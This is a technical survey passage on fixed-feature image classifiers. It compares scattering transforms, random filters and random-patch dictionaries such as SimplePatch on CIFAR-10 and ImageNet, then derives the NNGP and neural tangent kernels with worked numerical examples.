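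Together these two steps explain only 2 of the 10 points. Plain second-order features already reach 80.3% in Oyallon and Mallat's pipeline, 8 points above logistic regression. The main remaining differences are the logarithm and the Gaussian kernel. Oyallon and Mallat do not report results for a linear classifier on the same features, so it is unknown how much of the gap each one explains. Training methods probably don't explain the gap, since Zarka, Guth and Mallat enlarged their training set with mirrored and shifted copies of the images, which usually improves accuracy.

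Both headline figures come from methods that depart from a linear classifier on fixed features. The selection step adjusts the feature map to the labels, so the best result in the table for strictly fixed features is 81.5%. Zarka, Guth and Mallat train a matrix that reduces the 651 channels at each position to 512, then rescale the result at each position to a common norm. The classifier would still be linear with the matrix alone, but the rescaling makes it slightly nonlinear.

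Zarka, Guth and Mallat trained networks with a single layer of 8,192 learned filters, and the better ones had errors of 26.5% and 28.1%, about the same as logistic regression on scattering. ResNet-20, a trained 20-layer network, has an error of 8.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, Oyallon and Mallat's full pipeline has an accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 65.4% for the best trained network they cite.

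### ImageNet

Zarka, Thiry and colleagues computed scattering features for ImageNet with 16-pixel windows. Their first-order coefficients keep separate responses for four phases of the wavelet instead of taking the modulus. This gives 1,539 channels on a 14-by-14 grid, or 301,644 features. A linear classifier on them reaches 26.1% top-1 and 44.7% top-5 accuracy. Zarka, Guth and Mallat obtained 27.0% and 45.9% with the standard 1,251 channels and the same extra steps as on CIFAR-10, so these differences in setup had little effect on accuracy.

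Zarka, Thiry and colleagues then replaced the linear classifier with a network that has two hidden layers of 4,096 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative results to zero.

| Features | Classifier | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Scattering | Two hidden layers | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Fisher vectors | Linear SVM | 54.3% | 74.3% |
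| AlexNet | Trained with the features | 56.5% | 79.1% |

The hidden layers add 16 points of top-1 accuracy. Their only input is the scattering features, so those features must already contain the information that makes this gain possible. A linear classifier cannot use all of that information, because its output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature and cannot depend on combinations of features.

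A linear classifier can't, for example, detect whether two binary features are equal. Suppose an image belongs to class A if its features f₁ and f₂, each 0 or 1, are equal, and to class B if they differ. A linear score w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + b sums to w₁ + w₂ + 2b over the two cases of class A, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and to the same value over the two cases of class B, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score therefore can't be positive for both cases of A and negative for both cases of B. Adding one hidden unit, h = max(0, f₁ + f₂ − 1), solves the problem, because the score ½ − f₁ − f₂ + 2h is ½ for both cases of A and −½ for both cases of B.

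The 42.0% accuracy is a lower limit on what the features allow. Oyallon and colleagues could rebuild images well from coefficients with 16-pixel windows, so the features lose little of the picture. They also reached 57.0% by adding more learned layers. But hidden layers learn new features from the labels, so neither figure is the accuracy of a fixed-feature classifier.

A linear classifier on fixed features can do much better than 26%, as Fisher vectors show. This method, one of the strongest before 2012, computes about 20,000 SIFT descriptors per image and encodes them using statistics of unlabelled images. The encoding adds a nonlinear step after the local descriptors, and plain scattering has no such step. The Fisher vector result in the table also comes from averaging several models.

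### Why accuracy falls from digits to objects

Scattering reduces the variation that small shifts and bends cause among images of the same digit, but not the variation that background, viewpoint and structure cause among photographs of the same kind of object. This difference shows in the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between class averages with the spread within each class. Zarka, Guth and Mallat found that scattering raises the ratio from 19 to 130 on MNIST, but only from 6.7 to 12 on CIFAR-10.

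The window size is also harder to choose for objects than for digits or textures. For digits, Bruna and Mallat's best window is 8 pixels, about as large as the biggest displacements within a class. For textures it is the whole image, because position carries no information in a texture and a wider average gives a more precise estimate of its statistics. A dog can stand anywhere in the frame, which favours a wide window, but a wide window blurs the arrangement of its head and legs, which helps to identify it. Oyallon and Mallat use a quarter of the image width for both CIFAR and Caltech.

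In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) put a single linear layer on an unmodified scattering transform. They compared it with several trained networks, none pretrained on other datasets, on images ranging from textures to more varied ones.

| Dataset | Content | Scattering, linear | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuroTex | Textures | 94.6% | 99.5% |
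| EuroSAT | Satellite images of land use | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| MINC-2500 | Materials in everyday photographs | 40.6% | 69.6% |
| DTD | Textures named by adjectives, such as "striped" | 35.4% | 43.3% |

The gap is widest on MINC-2500, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the least texture-like of the four. There, the linear classifier's accuracy on the training images is within half a point of its accuracy on the test images. It cannot fit even the images it has, so more of the same kind would help little. This supports the explanation for ImageNet, that the features are not in a form a linear classifier can use.

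DTD consists of texture images, yet the accuracy on it is the lowest of the four. Part of the reason is a shortage of training data, since the classifier does 14 points better on the training images than on the test images. Images in the same class can also have very different average wavelet responses. For example, a zebra and a striped shirt both count as "striped", although their stripes differ in width, direction and contrast.

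Scattering can still be competitive outside the standard benchmarks when shifts and rotations are an important part of how the images differ. *Wavelet Scattering Networks for Identifying Radio Galaxy Morphologies* (2024) reports that a small neural network on scattering features sorts radio galaxies by shape with 79% accuracy. A convolutional network also reaches 79%, and a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, reaches 81%. The network on scattering features has about 11,000 trained parameters, while the convolutional network has about 290,000.

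## How far do random filters and random image patches go?

The wavelets in a scattering transform come from a theory of shifts and deformations. A simpler way to get filters is to fill them with random numbers or cut small patches out of the training images. Patches work better than wavelets. With a linear classifier, they reach 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.0% top-1 on ImageNet. Scattering features reach 72% to 82% on CIFAR-10, depending on the rest of the pipeline, and about 26% on ImageNet with a linear classifier.

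### Random cosines that imitate a kernel

Random features began as a way to avoid the huge table of similarities that a kernel method needs. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) replaced the table with random features whose inner products approximate the kernel. A fast linear classifier on these features gives nearly the same answers as the kernel method.

Their main example is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). To imitate it, draw D random directions ω₁, …, ω_D, with every entry taken from a standard normal distribution, and D random offsets b₁, …, b_D between 0 and 2π. The features are

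z(x) = √(2/D) · [cos(ω₁·x + b₁), …, cos(ω_D·x + b_D)]

This works because of an identity for the product of two cosines:

2 cos(ω·x + b) cos(ω·y + b) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2b)

Averaging over the offset b removes the last term. Averaging the remaining cosine over all directions ω gives exactly exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). If x and y are close, ω·(x − y) is near zero for most directions, so most cosines are near 1. If they are far apart, the cosines take positive and negative values that cancel. The same method works for any continuous kernel that depends only on x − y, with the directions drawn from that kernel's Fourier transform.

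The inner product z(x)·z(y) is an average over D random draws, so its typical error shrinks like 1/√D. Rahimi and Recht prove a bound for a variant that uses both the cosine and the sine of each ω·x and needs no offsets. For a given pair x and y,

P( |z(x)·z(y) − k(x, y)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−Dε²/2)

This bound requires about 1,060 directions to get within 0.1 of the kernel with 99% probability. Getting within 0.01 requires about 106,000, because ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many features. D must also grow roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions to make the error small for all pairs at once. *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features* (2015) shows that 1/√D is the best possible rate. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) shows that the more popular version, with the offsets, has the higher variance for the Gaussian kernel.

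Rahimi and Recht tested the method on tables of data instead of photographs. On 32,000 census records, 500 directions gave an error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, while an exact support vector machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. The method did badly on a forest-cover dataset, where its error with 5,000 directions was 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact support vector machine. Rahimi and Recht attribute such failures to the smooth cosines, which do poorly on tasks that require remembering many individual examples.

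*Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) compares several ways of drawing random features on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some approximate the kernel more closely than others, but the paper finds no significant difference in test accuracy. The kernel is a poor fit for photographs because it compares two images pixel by pixel. By this measure, a truck moved a few pixels to the left can be as different from the original as an unrelated picture. Random features of whole images have the same weakness. Random filters avoid much of it because they are applied to a small square at every position and their outputs are then averaged over regions.

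### Untrained convolutional filters

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested random filters in a simple pipeline for CIFAR-10. They take every 6-by-6 square of an image, normalise its brightness and contrast, and whiten it. They then compute its inner product with each of 1,600 filters d and pass the result through a soft threshold, which gives two features per filter:

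max(0, d·p − α) and max(0, −d·p − α)

Here p is the whitened square and α is a small constant. Finally, they average each feature over the four quadrants of the image and train a linear SVM on the resulting 12,800 numbers.

With random-noise filters, this pipeline classifies 73.2% of images correctly in cross-validation, which tests on held-out parts of the training set. A linear classifier on raw pixels gets about 40%, so most of the improvement over pixels doesn't depend on the choice of filter. The pipeline still depends partly on the data, because the whitening uses statistics of the training images.

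Stacking more layers of random filters helps little. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, trained a linear classifier on each of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, once with random weights and once with trained ones. They reduced every layer to about 9,000 features. The top-1 accuracies on ImageNet were:

| AlexNet weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
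|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| Trained on labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

Accuracy rises with each layer of the trained network, but in the random network it peaks at the second layer and then falls. This is probably because a random layer mixes its inputs without favouring the combinations that distinguish objects, so each further layer scrambles the information a little more.

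Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. They took one feature from each of 3,072 untrained networks, to match the number of pixel values in an image. Convolutional and residual networks all gave better features than the pixels, but a small convolutional network gave the best ones and larger residual networks did worse. On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 3.4% accuracy on pixels and 10.3% on 4,096 features from untrained 18-layer residual networks. Increasing the number of features to 31,568 raised accuracy only to 12.2%.

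Thiry and colleagues quote a higher figure, 18.9%, for an untrained nine-layer network on ImageNet. They credit it to Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Look, Listen and Learn*, but that paper reports 12.9% for its own untrained network, which has eight convolutional layers, and 18.3% for an untrained AlexNet. All these figures are well below the 26% that a linear classifier reaches on scattering features, though the untrained networks also use far fewer features.

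Some networks with random filters are much more accurate, but they are not fixed-feature classifiers. In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), the filters that span neighbouring pixels stay random, and training adjusts only the layers that mix their outputs at each position. A weighted sum of random filters is itself a filter, so adjusting the weights produces new, learned filters.

### Patches as filters

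Coates and Ng also used 1,600 whitened patches, cut at random from the training images, as filters. Cross-validated accuracy rose from 73.2% with noise to 78.1%, and test accuracy was 79.1%. Filters fitted to unlabelled patches by various algorithms did little better, reaching at most 80.1% with the same number of filters. The choice of encoding, the rule that turns a comparison with the filters into features, mattered more. When they kept only the best-matching filter for each square, random patches scored 70.1% in cross-validation, 8 points less than with the soft threshold.

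In the same year, *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) measured the effect of the other settings. Its filters are the centres of clusters of similar patches. With 1,600 centres, marking only the nearest one gives 68.6% accuracy, while a graded encoding that records how much closer than average each centre is gives 77.9%. Using 4,000 centres raises this to 79.6%. Taking patches at every second position instead of every position lowers accuracy by at least 3 points. Patches 6 pixels wide work best overall, and patches 12 pixels wide are no better, although they show more of the object. Coates and colleagues suggest that a limited number of filters can't cover the space of larger patches.

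*Representation Learning* (2012) conjectures that random or clustered patches work only because small patches have so few dimensions that a large sample includes something close to every common edge. If so, the method should fail for larger patterns such as faces or wheels, which vary in too many ways for a sample to cover.

Adding more patches keeps improving accuracy, but by less and less. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) reached 85.0% accuracy with 32,000 random features and 85.6% with 256,000, which Thiry and colleagues count as about 200,000 patches. Both models were trained with extra images made by altering the originals. Without those images, the larger model reached 84.2%.

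Recht and colleagues then tested their models on about 2,000 new photographs, collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. The accuracy of the large random-feature model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Trained networks also lost accuracy; a 110-layer residual network fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), fitted a straight line to the old and new accuracies of all the models. For a model with 85.6% on the old test set, the line predicts about 72% on the new one, so random features lose about as much as a trained network of the same accuracy would. Fitting features to labels therefore can't be the main cause of the drop. Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder.

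### The SimplePatch algorithm

Thiry and colleagues simplified the patch method further and made it efficient enough for ImageNet. Their version, SimplePatch, has five steps:

1. Sample patches uniformly at random from the training images. These stored patches form the dictionary. A 6-by-6 colour patch has 108 numbers.
2. Whiten every patch, both in the dictionary and in the image to be classified, by subtracting the average patch and multiplying by W = (λI + Σ)^(−1/2). Σ is the table of covariances between pixel values in patches, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by numbers near zero.
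3. At every position in the image, compute the distance from the local patch to each patch in the dictionary. Give the nearest 40% of the dictionary a 1 and the rest a 0. Do the same with the negatives of the stored patches, in which light and dark are swapped.
4. Average the 0s and 1s over small overlapping regions of the image.
5. Standardise the averages and train a linear classifier on them.

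Whitening changes which patches are close together. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so most of the distance between two raw patches comes from differences in overall brightness. Suppose patches have only two pixels, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The variance is then 1.9 along the direction where both pixels brighten together and 0.1 along the direction where one brightens and the other darkens. With λ = 0, whitening divides differences along the first direction by √1.9 ≈ 1.38 and along the second by √0.1 ≈ 0.32. A faint edge can then add as much to the distance between patches as a large change in brightness.

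To illustrate the encoding in step 3, suppose the dictionary holds five such two-pixel patches and the whitened image patch is p = (1, 2). Since 40% of five is two, the two stored patches nearest to p get a 1, and so do the two nearest negatives.

| Stored patch | Distance from p | Mark | Distance from p to the negative | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| B = (−1, 1) | 2.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 |
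| C = (3, 2) | 2.0 | 1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| D = (0, −2) | 4.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| E = (2, −1) | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |

The code for p is 10100 for the patches and 01010 for the negatives. D is the farthest patch from p, but its negative, (0, 2), is one of the closest matches. If the patch at the next position has the code 10001, averaging the two positions gives 1 for A, ½ for C and E, and 0 for the others. For each region of the image, the classifier thus receives the share of positions at which each stored patch was among the nearest. Before averaging, the similarity of two images is the number of marks they have in common at the same positions.

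The marks don't record the distances. C would get the same 1 at a distance of 1.1 as it does at 2.0. Thiry and colleagues also tried a graded version, in which a stored patch at distance r gets the value 1/(1 + e^(r − τ)), where τ is the distance of the farthest patch among the nearest 40%. In the example τ = 2.0, so A gets 0.73, C 0.50, B 0.44, E 0.24 and D 0.11.

A computer can carry out step 3 as a single convolution. The squared distance between a whitened image patch Wp and a whitened stored patch Wd is

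‖Wp‖² − 2 p·(WᵀWd) + ‖Wd‖²

The first term is the same for every stored patch, so it does not affect the ranking. The second term is the output of a filter WᵀWd that slides over the image, and the third term is a constant for each stored patch. SimplePatch is therefore a network with one hidden layer whose filters come from random patches instead of training.

With 60,000 patches, each CIFAR-10 image has at least 3.84 million features. A 6-by-6 patch fits into a 32-by-32 image at 27 × 27 positions, and averaging over 5-by-5 windows spaced 3 positions apart reduces these to an 8-by-8 grid for each patch.

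### Accuracy and ablations on CIFAR-10

SimplePatch scores 82.5% with 2,048 patches, 85.6% with 10,000 and 86.7% with 60,000. The graded version with 60,000 patches scores 86.9%. Thiry and colleagues match the best result of Recht and colleagues with a small fraction of the patches, but the encoding may not fully explain this, because they also trained the classifier differently.

The difference between marks and grades is tiny when 40% of the dictionary is marked, but Coates and colleagues lost 9 points by marking only the nearest cluster centre, which records far less about each patch. Marking one of 1,600 centres allows only 1,600 different codes, while marking 40% of a dictionary allows vastly more. Thiry and colleagues varied the number of marked patches from 10 to 1,500 out of 2,048 and found only minor changes in accuracy.

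They also changed the dictionary itself:

- Replacing the patches with random noise lowers accuracy from 86.7% to 78.6%, a loss of 8.1 points. Coates and Ng lost 4.9 points from the same change with 1,600 filters. The two pipelines differ, but there is no sign that using more noise filters makes up for the lack of patches.
- Replacing the CIFAR-10 patches with patches from ImageNet costs only 0.4 points at 2,048 patches. The patches therefore contribute what photographs have in common rather than anything specific to the ten classes.
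- Training the 2,048 patches together with the classifier, so that they become learned filters, changes accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The last result is the most surprising, because it means learning the filters of a single layer is barely better than sampling them. But the test covers only one small dictionary on CIFAR-10. The model also has only one layer of filters, so the test doesn't show how much training can gain by building features out of other features, which is how the trained AlexNet above gets most of its accuracy.

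Thiry and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the patches fill. They measured how quickly the distance from a patch to its nearest neighbours grows as more neighbours are counted, since this growth tends to be slower when the points fill more dimensions. Even after whitening, the estimate is only about 10% of the number of pixel values, or roughly 11 dimensions for a 6-by-6 patch. This supports the conjecture that a random sample can cover the space of small patches.

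### ImageNet

To save computation, Thiry and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and used only 2,048 patches. A linear classifier then reached 33.2% top-1 accuracy. At 128 by 128 pixels, with 12-by-12 patches, it reached 35.9%, or 36.0% with graded values. Both versions use the same number of patches, each covering the same share of the picture, and the same 9-by-9 grid of regions, which gives at least 166,000 features. The extra accuracy therefore comes from finer detail inside each patch.

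Adding one trained hidden layer at 64 pixels raises top-1 accuracy from 33.2% to 39.4%. On CIFAR-10, adding the layer gives 88.5%, close to the 89.1% that Thiry and colleagues list for AlexNet. As with scattering, results with a trained hidden layer do not count as fixed-feature results.

| Method on ImageNet | Patch or view | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained residual networks, linear classifier | Whole image | 12.2% | – |
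| SimplePatch, 64-pixel images | 6 pixels | 33.2% | 54.3% |
| SimplePatch, 128-pixel images, graded | 12 pixels | 36.0% | 57.6% |
| SimplePatch, 64-pixel images, one hidden layer | 6 pixels | 39.4% | 62.1% |
| BagNet, 224-pixel images | 9 pixels | – | 70.0% |
| BagNet, 224-pixel images | 17 pixels | – | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 224-pixel images | 33 pixels | – | 87.6% |

On ImageNet, SimplePatch beats scattering but not Fisher vectors, which also have fixed features and a published top-1 accuracy of 54.3%. Thiry and colleagues nevertheless write that it beats all earlier methods without learned features. Recht and colleagues reported only 35.1% for Fisher vectors in 2019, slightly below SimplePatch, but they say in a footnote that their implementation falls 17 points short of the published top-5 accuracy and that no public code reproduces the original. The published result also benefited from larger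 images and from averaging several models, so comparing it with SimplePatch does not show which features are better under equal conditions.

BagNet, at the bottom of the table, shows how much more information learned features can extract from a small patch. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) trained a deep network that processes only one small patch at a time and describes it with 2,048 features. A linear classifier turns each description into a score for every class, and BagNet averages the scores over all patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged.

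Thiry and colleagues call their hidden-layer SimplePatch model competitive with the 9-pixel BagNet, with top-5 accuracies of 62.1% and 70.0% respectively. This comparison favors SimplePatch, because its 6-pixel patches in a 64-pixel image cover as much of the scene as 21-pixel patches in a 224-pixel image. The 17-pixel BagNet, which reaches 80.5%, is a closer match in area. SimplePatch's classifiers can also use the positions of the patches, while BagNet's cannot. BagNet's main advantage is that it receives the same area at higher resolution.

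The gap therefore has little to do with the size of the patches. Brendel and Bethge found that many classes can be identified by small details. BagNet often recognises the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. SimplePatch stores only 2,048 patches for 1,000 classes, about two per class, and samples them without using the labels. A larger dictionary might help, since going from 2,048 to 60,000 patches added 4 points on CIFAR-10. Thiry and colleagues did not have the computing power to try this on ImageNet.

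## How does an infinitely wide network become a fixed kernel?

A neural network layer with random weights computes random features of an image, like the random cosines that approximate a Gaussian kernel. If the layer is infinitely wide, the similarity between two images' features doesn't depend on which weights were drawn, and a computer can calculate it from a formula without building the network.

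This also works for networks with many layers and, more surprisingly, for networks whose layers are all trained. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, call a network "weakly trained" if only its last layer learns and "fully trained" if all its layers do. At infinite width, a weakly trained network corresponds to the NNGP kernel and a fully trained one to the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Both kernels depend only on the network's design and the scale of its random weights, not on the training data.

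### Random weights and the NNGP kernel

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = √(2/m) · [v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + vₘ max(0, wₘ·x)]

Here wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j, vⱼ is its output weight, and max(0, z) is the ReLU function. Every weight starts as a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the factor √(2/m) keeps the output at a similar size for any width.

Now imagine drawing the whole network many times and recording its outputs on two images, x and x′. The output weights are independent and average zero, so products of different units cancel on average. The covariance of the two outputs is

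E[f(x) f(x′)] = 2 · E[max(0, w·x) · max(0, w·x′)]

With one hidden layer, this average is the same at every width. For a single network, the inner product of the m hidden features differs from the formula by an amount of order 1/√m, as with random cosines. Training only the output weights of a very wide network is therefore nearly the same as using the formula as a kernel.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended this to deep networks. A unit in the second hidden layer adds up a very large number of independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its input follows a Gaussian distribution. Its inputs for the two images, u and v, are jointly Gaussian, and three numbers describe them completely: the variance of each and their covariance. These three numbers determine the covariance after the next layer:

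Σₙₑₓₜ(x, x′) = 2 · E[max(0, u) · max(0, v)]

The calculation starts from the inner product x·x′ and repeats this step once per layer. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that at finite width, the covariances fluctuate around the calculated values with a variance that shrinks as 1/width.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the infinitely wide random network is called a "neural network Gaussian process", or NNGP. Lee and colleagues use it for Bayesian prediction, taking the random network as the initial guess and updating it with the training labels. The average prediction has the same formula as kernel ridge regression, with λ equal to the assumed variance of the label noise. The method also gives a variance for each prediction, which they found strongly correlates with the errors of trained networks.

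### Training every layer

The NTK comes from the gradient ∇f(x), the list of derivatives of the output with respect to every parameter. A gradient step on a training image xᵢ moves the parameters along ∇f(xᵢ). This changes the output on another image x in proportion to

K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

The kernel K therefore measures how much training on one image affects the output on another. To derive the full training process, let θ be the list of all parameters and suppose that training reduces the squared error ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² in infinitely small steps:

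dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

By the chain rule, the output on any image x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

This equation is exact for a network of any width, but at finite width K is random at the start and changes as the parameters move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the width goes to infinity, the initial kernel converges to one given by a fixed formula and does not change during training.

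The network with one hidden layer shows why training leaves the kernel unchanged:

1. The derivative of f with respect to vⱼ is √(2/m) · max(0, wⱼ·x). The derivative with respect to wⱼ is √(2/m) · vⱼx if the unit is active (wⱼ·x > 0) and zero otherwise. Both are of order 1/√m.
2. To fit the labels, the output has to change by an amount of order 1. All m units contribute, and gradient descent moves them so that their contributions add up. If each weight moves by d, the output changes by about m · (1/√m) · d, so d only needs to be about 1/√m.
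3. The weights have a typical size of 1 at the start. With 100 units, each moves by roughly a tenth of its size, and with a million units by roughly a thousandth.
4. The kernel is an average over units, and each active unit's contribution changes by about 1/√m. A unit can switch on or off only if wⱼ·x was already within about 1/√m of zero, which is true of a small share of units. The change in the kernel therefore vanishes as m grows.

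These are orders of magnitude, and the actual movement also depends on the images and labels. The hidden layer takes part in the learning, because many tiny movements add up to a substantial change in the output. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) found that in very wide networks the change in each hidden unit vanishes, but the combined length of all the changes does not. The paper concludes that it is too simple to say such networks learn no features. This finding is compatible with a constant kernel, because a combined change of order 1 is negligible next to the hidden layer's activation vector, whose length grows like √m.

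If K is constant, the network is equivalent to a linear model with the fixed features ∇f(x), computed at the initial weights. Its errors on the training images shrink exponentially, fastest along the directions in which the kernel varies most. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the remaining directions, which may be mostly noise. If the outputs start at zero and training continues to the end, the final classifier is the one that kernel ridge regression gives with this K and λ = 0, so it can be found by solving one system of linear equations instead of training the network.

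### A worked example at 60 degrees

For ReLU networks, the averages over random weights have closed forms. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, give them in terms of the angle θ between the two images. For images scaled to length 1, they are

κ₀ = 1 − θ/π

κ₁ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

The NTK of the network with one hidden layer is then

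K = cos θ · κ₀ + κ₁

as Bietti and Mairal (2019) show in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*. The term κ₁ comes from the gradients of the output weights, and is also the NNGP kernel of this network. The other term comes from the gradients of the hidden weights. Its factor κ₀ is twice the probability that a random unit is active on both images.

For two images 60 degrees apart, u = cos θ = 0.5. A random unit is active on both images with probability ⅓, and κ₀ is twice that, or 0.667. The second formula gives κ₁ = (0.866 + 2.094 · 0.5)/3.142 = 0.609. The kernel is 0.5 · 0.667 + 0.609 = 0.942, compared with 2 for identical images.

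| Angle | κ₀ | κ₁ (NNGP kernel) | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10° | 0.944 | 0.985 | 1.915 |
| 60° | 0.667 | 0.609 | 0.942 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Near an angle of zero degrees, κ₀ falls much faster than κ₁, so the NTK is more sensitive to small differences between images. Bietti and Mairal prove that the feature map of κ₁ is non-expansive, like the scattering transform, but that the NTK's feature map can increase distances by an arbitrarily large factor. For unit vectors 10 degrees apart, the NTK features are 2.4 times as far apart as the images, and at 1 degree they are 6.2 times as far apart. In return, the NTK can fit functions with finer variations. Its convolutional version is still stable to deformations, though the guarantee is weaker.

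Each additional hidden layer updates the kernel by the rule

new NTK = old NTK · κ₀ + κ₁

where κ₀ and κ₁ use the angle implied by the previous layer's NNGP kernel. In the example, that kernel is 0.609, which corresponds to an angle of about 52.5 degrees. The second hidden layer then gives κ₀ = 0.708 and κ₁ = 0.684, so the NTK is 0.942 · 0.708 + 0.684 = 1.351, compared with 3 for identical images. The NNGP similarity has risen from 0.5 for the raw images to 0.609 and then 0.684. With ever more layers it approaches 1 for every pair of images, so extreme depth makes all images look alike.

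The NTK of a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, is much like the older Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − x′‖). *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two kernels can represent exactly the same functions when inputs have length 1 and the network has biases and one hidden layer. The two also perform almost identically in the paper's experiments. Any special advantage the NTK has for photographs therefore has to come from convolution.

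### The convolutional recursion

In a convolutional network, the same filter slides over the whole image, so its responses at different positions are correlated. The exact algorithm of Arora and colleagues for the convolutional NTK (CNTK) therefore compares every position p in one image with every position p′ in the other. For each pair it stores a covariance S(p, p′) and a tangent value T(p, p′), which play the roles of the NNGP kernel and the NTK. Leaving out constant factors, the algorithm works as follows:

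1. **Start.** Compute the inner product of the colours at p and p′ for every pair of positions. Then apply the first convolution by adding up these values over the nine pairs (p + a, p′ + a), where a runs over the places in a 3-by-3 filter. The offset a is the same in both images because different filter weights are independent and their products cancel on average. S and T both start from this table.
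2. **ReLU.** Convert each S(p, p′) into an angle by dividing it by the typical sizes of the two responses, and apply the formulas for κ₀ and κ₁. Restore the sizes in the κ₁ term.
3. **Update.** Multiply T(p, p′) by κ₀ and add the κ₁ term, as in the fully connected rule. The κ₁ term also becomes the new S(p, p′).
4. **Next convolution.** Add up both tables over the nine matching offsets, and return to step 2 for the next layer.

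After the last ReLU, the algorithm combines the entries of T into a single number, the similarity of the two images. Each CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so each table has 1,024², or about 1.05 million, entries. For 224-by-224 images, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, 2,401 times as many, because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of pixels. The algorithm must repeat the calculation for every pair of images.

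### What global average pooling adds

Without pooling, the last layer has a separate weight for every position, and the kernel sums only the entries of T with p = p′. Convolution shifts p and p′ by the same amount, so these entries never depend on pairs with p ≠ p′, and each table needs only 1,024 numbers. Global average pooling averages each channel over all positions before the last layer, so the kernel averages T over every pair of positions and needs the full table.

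Two images on a ring of four pixels illustrate the difference. The first has a single bright pixel at position 0, and the second has one at position 2. Before any convolution, the only nonzero entry in their table is a 1 at (0, 2). Summing the entries with p = p′ gives 0, although the images are shifted copies of each other. Averaging all 16 entries gives 1/16, the same as comparing either image with itself.

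*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result for images that wrap around at the edges. Kernel regression with global average pooling makes the same predictions as kernel regression without pooling on a training set that contains every shifted copy of every image. For CIFAR-10, that larger training set would have 51.2 million images and need a table of 2.6 quadrillion similarities, while pooling needs only the 2.5 billion similarities between the original images.

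Treating all shifts as equivalent can also do harm, because wrapping a photograph around its edges can cut an object in half. Li and colleagues therefore propose local average pooling, which covers only shifts of a few pixels and improves accuracy.

Arora and colleagues also leave the first and last layers untrained in the network that their pooled CNTK describes. These layers have far fewer weights than the others, so in a finite network their weights would move relatively more and could change the kernel.

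### Kernels without the gradient term

Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, keep the layer-by-layer construction but drop the tangent table. Their compositional kernels store only the inner products between positions in the two images and apply three operations to them:

- **Convolution** adds up the entries over matching offsets, as above.
- **Average pooling** over 2-by-2 blocks averages the 16 entries that link a block in one image to a block in the other. Each image then has a quarter as many positions, so the table has a sixteenth as many entries.
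- **Embedding** applies a nonlinear function to each entry, such as κ₁ for ReLU.

Five rounds of pooling reduce a 32-by-32 image to one position, and the remaining entry is the similarity of the two images. Shankar and colleagues note that these kernels can be expressed as NNGP kernels, so they correspond to networks in which only the last layer learns. The kernels do not describe what happens when gradient descent trains the other layers.

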